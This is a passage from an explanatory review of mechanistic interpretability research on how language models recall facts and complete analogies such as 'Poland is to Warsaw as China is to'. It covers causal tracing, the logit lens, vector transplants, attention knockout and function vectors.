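| Kind of answer | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | little or no fall | 20% |
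| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

Geva and colleagues measured 60% for the subject, halfway between exact recall and guesswork, as one would expect if their prompts included both kinds.

The row for heuristics recall is harder to explain. Blocking the subject raised the probability of answers that follow from the prompt's wording, which makes sense if the subject only interferes. But a model that infers "Japan" from "Hirashima Hideyoshi" has to use the name, and blocking it lowered the probability only slightly. Perhaps the information had already reached the final position through the words in between. Saynova and colleagues leave this open.

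Finally, they trained a small neural network to identify the kind of answer from causal-tracing results alone, at the first and last tokens of the subject and at the final position. It was right for 72% to 78% of the test items, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. Generic continuations were the easiest to recognise. In GPT-2 XL, the classifier correctly labelled 180 of 250 cases of exact recall and mislabelled 52 of the other 70 as heuristics recall, so it is weakest at the distinction that matters most here. Its score for this model may also be somewhat inflated, because the exact-recall set contains only 191 different facts, each in several wordings, and wordings of the same fact may appear in both the training and the test items. The Llama 2 sets have about 600 facts and gave slightly higher scores, so this overlap can't be the main reason the classifier works.

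### How far to trust the sorting

Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some cues. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects for which no filter found a cue. It connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The filters can also miss cues in real names. One example of exact recall is "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", completed with "Singapore", where Ong is a common surname. No name filter applies to the capital-of relation, although the spelling of a city's name often suggests its country.

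The results also depend on how probable the answer is. The final position mattered more for the least probable answers of each kind than for the most probable ones, so the difference between recall and guesswork may partly be a difference in the model's certainty. The three models date from 2019 and 2023, so the thresholds may not suit current models.

Page views are a less useful proxy for recognition in newer models. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on public figures, and they recognised nearly all of them, including those in the lowest third by page views. The models also matched slightly misspelled names to the right person, so they may also match an invented name to a real person if the names are similar.

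A model can have memorised a fact and still answer from a cue. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked them for the numbers. Three cues predicted the smaller models' choices better than their own numbers did: how well known each river was, which came first in the question, and how closely its name was associated with the question's wording. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their numbers when those were reliable. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that 22 models tended to pick well-known wrong answers over less-known right ones in multiple-choice questions. So a model is likely to have memorised a fact about a famous subject, but it can also choose a famous answer without using the fact.

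PRISM's most serious problem is that it discards cases like Astrid Lindgren, who is famous and whose name is also a cue. In such cases the model may have used the stored fact, the cue or both. The cue-based answers PRISM keeps all involve invented subjects, and the recalled answers all involve well-known real ones, so the internal differences between them could partly reflect whether the model has heard of the subject, not how it found the answer. Discarding mixed cases is reasonable for a method that aims at clean examples, but it leaves open how the model answered in Lindgren's case. Running the classifier on such cases wouldn't settle this, because nobody could check its results.

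### When the prompt states a false fact

Copying is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can write a prompt where copying and recall give different words. Ortu, Jin and colleagues, in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model that copies should continue with "Google", and one that recalls the fact with "Apple". They made 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact for each of two models. GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, preferred the false answer in 96% of them. The much larger Pythia-6.9B gave the true one about 30% of the time.

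Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to split the scores of the true answer, "Apple", and the false word, "Google", into contributions from individual components. Attention heads in the later layers made most of the difference. Several of them attended to "Google" and raised its score. Two heads in GPT-2 small favoured "Apple", mainly by attending to "Google" and lowering its score. When the researchers multiplied these two heads' attention weights on the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia had a similar effect. Removing the two heads from GPT-2 small reduced its share of true answers from about 4% to under 1%.

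Two reproductions from 2025 make it less clear what this apparent switch between copying and memory controls. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small ranked the right word first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts when the prompt contained no false statement. The main findings held after they removed the other facts. The findings held less well in Llama 3.1 8B, where boosting the two strongest heads or switching off the main copying head raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

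Changing the prompt's wording had as large an effect as intervening on the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 49.8% of cases, up from 5%. Many of the original "Google" answers evidently came from the model's tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way.

Another flaw in the test items is that many of the subjects contain the right answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007" or "Honda Aviator", so a model can produce "Microsoft" by copying it from the subject. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, counted such hints in 62% of the GPT-2 items. With the two heads boosted tenfold, the model gave the true answer for 71% of the items with a hint and only 23% of those without. In another 45% of the items without a hint, it produced neither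 the true nor the false word. For GPT-2 small, then, much of what looked like recall overriding copying was the model copying the answer from the subject instead of copying the false word. Pythia's items had fewer hints, and its results depended on them less.

Campregher and colleagues also tested prompts that stated the true fact first. On these prompts, boosting the two heads made GPT-2 small repeat the true answer less often, in under 70% of cases with a tenfold boost. The heads appear to suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true. In Pythia, the role of some heads depended on the topic. For example, one favoured the false answer for locations but the true one for languages. A head that favours recall in prompts about companies may therefore behave differently in prompts about capitals.

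Later work also suggests that a model may have a fact firmly stored and still give a contradicting answer from the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a contradicting text in at least 94% of cases, and almost as often for facts they were certain of as for facts they weren't. The same paper cites an experiment in which an unrelated passage before a question made six models abandon their trained answer more than 60% of the time. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that researchers who steer a model by altering its internal vectors can induce copying more easily than recall.

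If heads like those in GPT-2 small are active in the Warsaw analogy, they would lower the score of "Warsaw", the only capital in the prompt. This would help "Beijing" get the highest score without contributing to the recall of China's capital.

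## Watching the subject turn into the answer, and transplanting the step

If "Beijing" is neither a guess nor a copied word, the model has to get from China to its capital somewhere in its layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for the layer where this happens, then moved the step they found there into unrelated prompts. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023; published at a conference in 2024) is the main source of the idea that a language model applies something like a capital-of operation. Word2Vec is a method for producing the kind of word vectors that Mikolov and colleagues used to solve analogies by arithmetic. The paper's abstract uses Poland, Warsaw, China and Beijing as its example.

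### From "Poland" to "Warsaw" at layer 19

The main model in the study is GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. A typical prompt contains a question about the capital of Somalia, the answer "Mogadishu", and the same question about Poland. Merullo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last position, just before the answer. Up to layer 11 the lens shows nonsense. From layer 15 to layer 18 the top word is "Poland", and from layer 19 to the end it is "Warsaw".

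They describe this in programming terms. The model first prepares an argument, "Poland", then applies a function, get_capital, which returns "Warsaw". After that the top word stays the same, which they call saturation. The switch typically happens when a feed-forward layer adds its output to the residual stream, so they interpreted that layer as applying the function.

Averaged over the prompts that a model answered correctly, the subject first rises in rank, and then the answer overtakes it. Merullo and colleagues saw this pattern in most of their models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. They also saw it in two tasks that involve no facts about the world, capitalising a colour word ("brown" to "Brown") and putting a verb in the past tense. The pattern disappeared when the prompt already contained the answer. If an earlier sentence in the prompt says that the capital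 of Poland is Warsaw, the lens shows "Warsaw" from layer 16 and never shows "Poland".

This is suggestive, but the logit lens only reads vectors. "Poland" could be visible at the last position, like "Texas" in the Dallas prompt, while the model gets "Warsaw" from somewhere else. Geva and colleagues, for example, found attention carrying finished answers from the subject's position.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, repeated the lens readings without a worked example, using prompts like "As we all know, the capital of France is". In the 12-layer GPT-2 small, the country becomes noticeable at layer 9 and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. Two attention heads attend to the country and copy its name to the last position. When Lv and colleagues passed a country's vector through the matrices of one of these heads,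 correct capitals appeared among the five highest-scoring words. Some capitals appeared even when they used the country's vector from before the first layer. So part of the step from country to capital takes place in an attention head, before the feed-forward layer at which the top word changes.

Lv and colleagues also explain why nothing seems to happen after the switch. Merullo and colleagues tracked the answer's rank, and an answer can stay in first place while its probability falls. In GPT-2 small, the probability of the right capital drops sharply in the last two layers, where the model shifts probability towards common words such as "and". Suppressing this shift raised the probability of the right capital from 5.5% to 25.9%.

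All these prompts contain the word "capital", so they can show how a model applies a relation that the prompt names, but not how it would infer the relation from "Poland is to Warsaw". *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats recall as a function with an argument, but locates the function differently. It identifies the function with early-layer vectors at the words that express the relation, the argument with early-layer vectors at the subject, and the returned value with late-layer vectors at the last position. These locations are compatible with a late switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw", since information from the word "capital" in the early layers could determine what the late layers add.

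### Moving the step into a nonsense prompt

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the output of the feed-forward layer would turn other countries into their capitals as well. The procedure was a form of patching:

1. They ran GPT-2 Medium on a capital-city question and saved what the feed-forward layers added at the last position around the switch.
2. They wrote a nonsense prompt, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model wants to continue the pattern with "China", and nothing in the prompt suggests capitals.
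3. They ran the model on the nonsense prompt, but replaced the outputs of feed-forward layers 18 to 23 with vectors from the capital-city question.
4. They checked how high "Beijing" ranked in the final output.

The model ranked "Beijing" first. If the saved vectors had mainly contained the answer to the original question, the model would have named that question's capital instead. Across all countries, the correct capital rose from about 10th place to about 3rd. Capitals of US states rose from 17th to 4th, even though the vectors came from a question about a country. The past tense of regular verbs rose from 7th to 3rd, and that of irregular verbs from 6th to 3rd.

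| Task | Right answer became the top word | Transplant had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capitalising a word | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The ranks make the transplant look more successful than these percentages do, because the study averages one divided by the rank, which gives first places heavy weight. An average of one third corresponds to "3rd place", and the 21.3% of capitals in first place contribute almost two thirds of it. The remaining capitals, averaged the same way, were in about 6th or 7th place.

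When the transplant failed, the top word was usually still the country. Sometimes it was the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had only weakly linked some countries to their capitals, for instance because its training text rarely mentioned them. Newer models can make a similar error without any transplant. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state or country containing a given city. It answered 55 of 97 questions correctly, and most of its wrong answers named the state or country instead of its capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich.

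Words that the model splits into several tokens caused further failures. GPT-2 represents "purple" as one token but "Purple" as "Pur" and "ple", so the transplant has to turn "purple" into "Pur", which also begins many other words.

Replacing the output of a single layer also raised the right answer, but not to the top. The gain was about the same for any layer from 18 onwards. This suggests that several layers in a row make similar changes, and that the sudden switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" comes partly from looking only at the top word. Two words' scores can approach each other gradually over several layers, but the top word changes only when they cross.

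In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the transplant worked well for capital letters but had a very weak effect on capital cities. GPT-J may handle capital cities less generally than GPT-2 Medium does, or the researchers, who had picked the layers for GPT-2 Medium by hand, may have chosen the wrong layers for GPT-J. Their data are consistent with both explanations. The evidence for a transplantable capital-of step therefore comes mainly from one small model from 2019.

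### Does it only work for one-to-one relations?

Countries and capitals in the study are matched one-to-one. Merullo and colleagues also ran the lens on three relations that are not one-to-one, from an animal to its kind, a person to their nationality, and a country to its official language. For these relations the subject hardly rose in rank before the answer appeared, even though GPT-2 Medium answered more than 70% of the nationality and language questions correctly. They concluded that the model uses the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, and noted that arithmetic on word vectors fails for relations that are not one-to-one.

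The evidence for this restriction is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Another one-to-one relation, from a noun to its plural, also gave mostly negative results, so being one-to-one doesn't guarantee the pattern. The comparison also relies on the lens. Even if "Argentina" never becomes the top word at the last position, the model may still apply a general official-language operation at the subject's position and move only "Spanish" to the last position. The restriction also excludes *Persuasion* and Jane Austen, because one author can write many books.

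### What removing the feed-forward layers shows

The transplant indicates what the late feed-forward layers can do. To find out when a model needs them, Merullo and colleagues removed them from the top of the model downwards, using two sets of prompts. Each prompt gives a worked example, then lists coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The two sets differ only in whether the example's answer is capitalised. If it is "Silver", the model has to turn the "brown" in the text into "Brown", which the prompt doesn't contain, whereas if it is "silver", the model can copy "brown".

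Removing 24 feed-forward layers from BLOOM, with 39 billion parameters in total, reduced accuracy by 73%, to 1%, when the model had to produce a word from memory, but by only 17% when it could copy the word from the prompt. (These are presumably percentage points, since the first drop leaves 1%.) Removing so many layers could easily damage the model in general, but that would have hurt both versions of the task, so the contrast is good evidence that the removed layers matter specifically for words that are not in the prompt.

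In this task, though, the model has to recall a word's capitalized spelling rather than a fact about the world. In the same test on country capitals, accuracy again fell much sooner when the answer had to come from memory. But the easy version of that test states outright that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, so the two versions differ by far more than a letter.

The ablation also can't show whether the layers hold a relational operation or a list of stored facts. Removing the layers destroys the answers whether they hold one operation for all countries or a separate entry for each.

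Another experiment with the colour words comes closer to deciding this. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the top third of the feed-forward layers reduced accuracy on the "Brown" version from 41% to 4.5%. Adding one fixed vector in their place raised it to 29.5%, and subtracting the vector instead reduced it to zero. A single vector can't contain a separate entry for each colour, so for capital letters, much of what the removed layers did was the same for all words. But no spelling rule turns China into Beijing, so it is less obvious how a fixed vector could help there.

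### How one fixed vector can give many capitals

Adding the same vector each time can give a different capital for each country if the country's own vector does part of the work. Let $x$ be the vector at the last position of the nonsense prompt about China, $o$ the sum of the transplanted vectors, and $E$ the unembedding matrix. If we ignore normalization, the scores simply add up:

$$E(x + o) = Ex + Eo$$

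Write $s_{\text{Beijing}}(x)$ for the score that $x$ gives "Beijing", and likewise for other words. After the transplant, "Beijing" leads "Warsaw" by

$$\big[s_{\text{Beijing}}(x) - s_{\text{Warsaw}}(x)\big] + \big[s_{\text{Beijing}}(o) - s_{\text{Warsaw}}(o)\big]$$

If $o$ raises every capital by about the same amount, the second bracket is close to zero, and the order of the capitals depends only on $x$. The table shows this with invented scores for China and Kenya. The fixed vector gives "Warsaw" one extra point, as might happen if the vector came from a question about Poland.

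| Word | China's vector | Kenya's vector | Fixed vector | China + fixed | Kenya + fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12 | 3 | −5 | 7 | −2 |
| Kenya | 2 | 12 | −5 | −3 | 7 |
| panda | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Beijing | 8 | 1 | +4 | **12** | 5 |
| Nairobi | 0 | 7 | +4 | 4 | **11** |
| Warsaw | 1 | 1 | +5 | 6 | 6 |

China's vector alone ranks "China" first and "panda" second. The fixed vector moves country names down the ranking and city names up, so "Beijing" ranks first. For Kenya, the same fixed vector gives "Nairobi". The fixed vector makes the answer a city but contains no fact about either country. The country's own vector determines which city.

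This interpretation still needs testing. The normalization is a minor problem, because it mostly divides all scores by the same number, which doesn't change their order. The attention heads in layers 19 to 23 are a bigger problem, because they keep running during the transplant and the added vector may change their output. The sum leaves out that change.

Several results fit this interpretation. Before the transplant, the right capital already ranked about 10th among roughly 50,000 tokens, even though the prompt had nothing to do with capitals, so the country's vector must already have favoured it strongly. This resembles Linzen's C-only baseline for word vectors. The interpretation would also explain why Vienna came out as the capital of Armenia. If Armenia's vector hardly favours "Yerevan", raising the scores of all city names will put some better-known city on top.

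Adding the vector also raised the share of capital-city questions that GPT-2 Medium answered without a worked example from 5.6% to 33%. Without the vector, the model tends to begin a full sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". In this case the vector mainly seems to make a city name more likely to come next.

More direct support comes from GPT-2 small, where Lv and colleagues examined the feed-forward layer at which the capital overtakes the country. They split the layer's output into a part that rescales what earlier components had written and a part that is the same for every prompt. They compared this constant part and the complete output with the direction from the country's output vector to the capital's. Within the plane containing these two vectors, the constant part had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with that direction, where 1 is a perfect match, while the complete output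 had a similarity of only 0.361.

A constant vector can point from France to Paris and also from Japan to Tokyo only if these directions have something in common, and the obvious candidate is that each leads from a country to a city. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because in two dimensions about one random direction in ten would match at least that well. Lv and colleagues also warn that the logit lens would have missed this, because it gives both the country and the capital a probability of practically zero when applied to the layer's output alone.

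Turkey would make a good test. Suppose the vector for Turkey favours "Istanbul" over "Ankara". If the transplanted vector raises all cities equally, the model will answer "Istanbul". The model will answer "Ankara" only if the transplanted vector raises capitals more than other cities, which it can do if the output vectors of capitals share something that those of other cities lack. A researcher could transplant one vector from questions about capitals and another from questions about largest cities. If both give the same city for Turkey, the capital vector only raises city names. If the answer changes, the capital vector carries more of the relation, although the step may still be a plain addition.

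### Measuring what the subject and the relation contribute

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured such contributions in a model running normally. They divided the answer's score among the model's components, then split each attention head's share into the part that came from the subject and the part that came from the words expressing the relation. Their 106 prompts, such as "Fact: England has the capital city of", covered ten relations, and they mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

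They sorted the components into four groups:

- Subject heads get at least ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. They add facts about the subject even when the prompt asks for something else. One of them raises "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
- Relation heads get at least ten times as much from the relation as from the subject. For the England prompt, one of them raises "city", but also "London", "Paris", "Delhi" and "Dublin".
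- Mixed heads draw on both.
- Feed-forward layers at the last position raise many answers of the right kind without favouring the right one. For the England prompt, they raised "Budapest" and "Oslo" most, and "London" was not even among the top 50 words.

"London" scores highest because both sides add to its score. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has to recognise multiples of 6. It could add one point if a number is divisible by 2, add another if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5. Only multiples of 6 then score above zero, though neither part of the model tests for divisibility by 6.

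To find out how much each group matters, they removed its direct contribution to the output and measured the loss, which rises as the right answer becomes less probable. The last column of the table converts the loss for capital cities into a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| Group removed | Share of the answer's score, all relations | Loss for capital cities | Typical probability of the right capital |
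|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.41 | 24% |
| Subject heads | 18% | 2.36 | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 27% | 2.69 | 7% |
| Relation heads | 24% | 4.32 | 1.3% |
| Feed-forward layers | 30% | 4.55 | 1.1% |

Removing the feed-forward layers does the most damage, even though they don't distinguish London from Oslo. Likewise, if the fixed vector were missing from the invented table above, "Beijing" would still rank above the other cities, but below "China" and "panda".

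These measurements suggest another explanation for the switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues interpret it as a feed-forward layer turning one word into the other. But if feed-forward layers mostly raise the scores of city names in general, attention heads may have already brought the score for "Warsaw" close to that for "Poland", and the feed-forward layer may have added only the remaining difference. Both explanations predict the same lens readings. However, Chughtai and colleagues didn't study GPT-2 Medium, so it is uncertain whether its late layers work this way.

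The division is also less tidy than the four groups imply. The boundaries between types of heads are somewhat arbitrary, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge. The words that the feed-forward layers raised for England include Birmingham, Manchester, Leeds and Hull, which could mean that some information about England had reached them. (Across subjects, though, the layers favoured much the same answers.)

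In Pythia-6.9b, a larger model, one relation head raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the words "plays the sport of". When the researchers blocked those words from attending to the athlete's name, the head raised the same sports for everyone. Information about the athlete had evidently reached those words before the head attended to them. The researchers expect larger models to use more sophisticated mechanisms, so the clean separation may not hold in the models people use today.

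If something similar happens in the Warsaw analogy, a subject head would add support for "Beijing" because of its association with China, whatever the prompt asks for, and other components would add support for capitals because of the first pair. Replacing "Warsaw" with "zloty" should then leave the subject head's contribution largely unchanged and alter the other components' contributions. Whether the model answers "yuan" would depend on the size of each contribution, as in the hypothetical model that changed its odds by a factor of 240 and still answered "Beijing".

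### Why training might produce an addition

*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can lead a single-layer transformer to answer by adding a vector for the relation. The model combines the earlier words of the prompt through attention, rescales the result to length one, and adds it to the vector of the last word.

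The proof assumes that word vectors already have a convenient structure. Each relation has a vector $a$, each subject shares a component $b$ with its object, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. Apart from noise and other meanings of the words, China is $0.1a + b$ and Beijing is $a + b$. Each relation has only two possible answers, so the other capital, say Tokyo, is $a - b$.

Adding $a$ to China gives $1.1a + b$. With all word vectors scaled to the same length, one can calculate how well each word matches before and after the addition:

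| Word | Before adding $a$ | After adding $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Beijing | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| Tokyo | −0.64 | 0.07 |

"Beijing" overtakes "China", while its lead over "Tokyo" stays at 1.41. The addition favours capitals, and the component that China and Beijing share determines which capital comes out ahead, as in the additive interpretation of the transplant.

Bu and colleagues show that a model trained on question-and-answer sentences, which contain a word for the relation, learns to extract $a$ almost exactly. With low enough noise and enough example pairs in the prompt, its error rate on new prompts falls below any chosen level. The model can also extract $a$ from one prompt's example pairs and add it to a different subject of the same relation, which corresponds to the transplant. A model trained on bare word pairs, such as "Japan Tokyo France Paris", also picks up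 the components of individual facts, and its error rate stays above a fixed level, about 20% in a simulation.

So training can produce addition, at least in this setting. But the theory assumes the link between a country and its capital, which is what makes a capital hard to derive. China and Beijing share $b$ because the researchers built the vectors that way, while a real model has to learn the link from text. The theory also covers only single-token answers, and Bu and colleagues say it is not a general explanation of how language models handle facts.

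### Selecting an answer instead of adding to it

A model could also store several facts in the subject's vector and use the relation to let only one of them through. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied this in one-layer transformers that learned random facts about 4,096 invented subjects. In the successful models, each subject's vector was roughly the sum of the vectors for all its answers. A feed-forward layer then worked like a gate, passing the answer for the requested relation and blocking the others. In plain addition, by contrast, the relation contributes the same amount for every subject.

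They tested this by freezing a trained model and making up new random facts. They gave the subjects new vectors that encoded these facts in the same format, and changed nothing else. The frozen feed-forward layer still gave many of the right answers, although it had never encountered the facts. So in these small models, the selecting step is general, and the individual facts are in the subjects' vectors. The errors of models too small to store everything fit this explanation. Between 78% and 84% of them were correct facts about the subject for a different relation, like answering "yuan" to a question about China's capital.

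The evidence is weaker for pretrained models. Ravfogel and colleagues took facts that each of three models knew and trained probes to predict the answer's output vector from the subject's internal vector. The probes ranked the right answer first in 53% to 55% of cases, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right in 14% to 18%. This supports the assumption that China's vector already contains something about Beijing. But it doesn't show that the models use this information, and the result would hold equally for a model that adds and a model that selects.

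The transplant can't settle this either, because it replaces the late feed-forward outputs with fixed vectors that are the same for China and Kenya. "Beijing" still ranks first, so addition at those layers can be enough to produce the answer. In a normal run, GPT-2 Medium may do better on countries like Armenia than it does with the transplant, because its feed-forward outputs can then vary with the country.

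## Following the relation from the first pair to the answer

In the Warsaw analogy, a model has to get the relation from the first pair and bring it to the final "to" before it can either add the relation or use it to select an answer. Lee and colleagues tried to trace this path in Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. For each model, they used the 500 solved and 500 failed analogies they had sampled after filtering.

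### Which words the final position reads

They began with attention knockout. In each test they blocked the final "to" from attending to one earlier part of the prompt (A, B, "as" or C) in a fifth of the model's layers, all neighbouring. They counted how many of the solved analogies the model still got right, but for failed ones they could only check whether the answer changed.

Blocking A made hardly any difference. Blocking B or C in the middle and upper layers noticeably lowered accuracy, and the effect of blocking B came at slightly earlier layers. In failed analogies, blocking "as" in the early and middle layers also changed many answers, so the vector at that word may have contributed to the mistakes.

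The effect of C is unsurprising because C names the thing the prompt asks about. The effect of B is more informative, although the shortcut filter had already removed the analogies that the models could solve without B. The knockout also shows that the final position gets information directly from B, and in which layers this happens.

The models may still use A. "Warsaw" comes after "Poland", so the vector at "Warsaw" can already contain the fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital by the time the final "to" attends to it. But the result would be the same if a model used "Warsaw" only to infer that the answer should be a city. Linzen's baseline without A raised the same concern about word vectors. Blocking "Warsaw" from attending to "Poland" would help distinguish these two explanations, but Lee and colleagues only blocked attention from the final position.

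### Having the model describe its own vectors

To find out what the vectors at B and C contain, Lee and colleagues used Patchscopes, a form of patching in which the model generates text describing one of its own internal vectors. They inserted each vector into a second prompt, at the position of a placeholder "x", and read the model's continuation.

They looked for facts about an entity and for the relation. To test for facts, the second prompt listed short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ended in "x". They counted a success if the model's description of "x" mentioned at least one name that also appears somewhere in 100 Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. To test for the relation, the second prompt gave three solved examples, including "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", and then an unfinished one. For the vector at "Arthur Conan Doyle", for instance, the unfinished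 example was "The Sign of Four is to x", which the model should continue with "author of".

In both solved and failed analogies, facts about B and C were readable up to the middle and upper layers, but the relation was readable much less often in the failed ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models fail when they lack information about the relation, even though they have the facts about the entities.

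One weakness of the prompts for the relation is that they supply the other half of the pair. A model given "The Sign of Four" and a vector for Conan Doyle can infer "author of" from the two, whether or not the vector contained it. For the vector at C, the prompt supplies D, the correct answer. In a capital-city analogy, the model could also copy "capital of" from the first solved example.

This doesn't explain the gap between solved and failed analogies, since both went through the same prompts. But the failed analogies may involve more obscure books and composers, for which the model has more trouble naming the relation in any prompt. The knowledge check excludes facts the model can't produce, but not those it can barely produce. A simple control would be to take the vector for Conan Doyle from an ordinary sentence about him. If the model produces "author of" just as often, we learn little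 from this method about what happened in the analogy. Lee and colleagues don't report such a control, so their reading experiments are suggestive at best, and the conclusion depends more on whether changing the vectors changes the answers.

### Repairing wrong answers

Lee and colleagues made two attempts to repair failed analogies. They limited both to three relations: official-language-of, author-of and composer-of.

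They began by replacing the first pair of each failed analogy with the first pair of an analogy that had the same relation and that the model had solved. If the model still failed, they copied the vector at B onto "as", trying every combination of source and target layers. They reported the combination that corrected the most answers.

| Model | Repaired by a new first pair | Repaired by patching, of the rest | Repaired in total | Never repaired |
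|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% | 44.7% |

These experiments separate three things a model needs to complete an analogy. It has to know the facts, which the filters had checked. It has to extract the relation from the first pair, and if replacing that pair fixes the answer, the model presumably had trouble with this step. It also has to apply the relation to C. If a good first pair doesn't help but moving B's vector onto "as" does, the relation was apparently available at B but didn't get far enough beyond it. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mostly struggle to find the relation and then apply it fairly easily.

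The division into extracting and applying is less certain than the table suggests. The models had already solved between 43% and 57% of the filtered analogies, so even a randomly chosen new first pair might repair a good share of the failures. The new pairs repaired somewhat less than that, perhaps because some values of C are hard after any first pair. Showing that the original pair caused the failures would also require swapping in first pairs from other *failed* analogies and finding that they repair fewer answers.

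Lee and colleagues chose the best layers for patching using the same analogies on which they report the gain. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, so they had 1,600 combinations of source and insertion layers to choose from. Selecting the best one inflates the reported gain, though probably not by a huge amount, because the combinations that worked formed a more orderly pattern than chance would produce. They took vectors from B at layers up to the middle of the model and inserted them at early layers of "as". Choosing the layers on one half of the failures and measuring the gain on the other half would give a fairer figure.

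Even with a fair number, we would not know why the patch works. In the earliest layers, the vector at B contains little more than the identity of the word, so copying it onto "as" is close to writing "Poland is to Warsaw Warsaw China is to". The patch may work only because repeating B gives it more weight. It also overwrites whatever the model had stored at "as", which the knockout had linked to wrong answers. A better test would use a vector that carries a different relation. If the vector at "zloty" in "Poland is to zloty", placed in the Warsaw prompt, changed the answer from "Beijing" to "yuan", it would be hard to argue that the patch had only erased what was stored at "as".

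One preliminary result concerns capitals themselves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B*, Alagbe, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each of many small internal features contributes to an answer. When they suppressed four features with labels like "analogies", the model completed "Paris is to France as Berlin is to" with "France". The test included only three capital analogies, and an automatic system had written the feature labels.

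### Packing the relation into one vector

Other researchers have tried to capture a relation in a single vector that they can move between prompts. Two teams published this idea in October 2023. Their prompts were similar to analogies, but showed several example pairs before the new item instead of one.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To get a vector that depended on the examples and not on the item being queried, they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated item such as "Plum" and saved the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without any examples and inserted the saved vector at the arrow. On 18 tasks, including country to capital, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. Without the vector, they reached 10% to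 20%.

They also gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector of another. With examples of verbs in the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. So the vector can override the examples, at least in tasks with verbs, letters and lists, which were the only ones tested.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from attention heads:

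1. They ran the model on many prompts with correct example pairs and saved each head's average output at the last position.
2. They ran it on prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, so that no relation connected the pairs.
3. They inserted one head's saved output into the shuffled run and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They added up the saved outputs of the heads with the largest effects, for example ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J. The sum is the function vector.

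Adding this vector to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These averages include only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but adding the country-capital vector changed the continuation to Amsterdam.

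The heads that make up the function vector mainly attend to the answers in the example pairs, which are the counterparts of B, and this agrees with Lee and colleagues' knockout experiment. The vector works best in the early and middle layers and loses most of its effect in the late ones, so it seems to start a computation that later layers have to complete. Merullo and colleagues, in contrast, transplanted their capital-city vectors into the last quarter of GPT-2 Medium.

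It is less certain that such vectors form in a plain analogy. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to appear only at the colon just before an answer, and the Warsaw analogy has no colon. The paper also reports that function vectors did not make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples, possibly for technical reasons.

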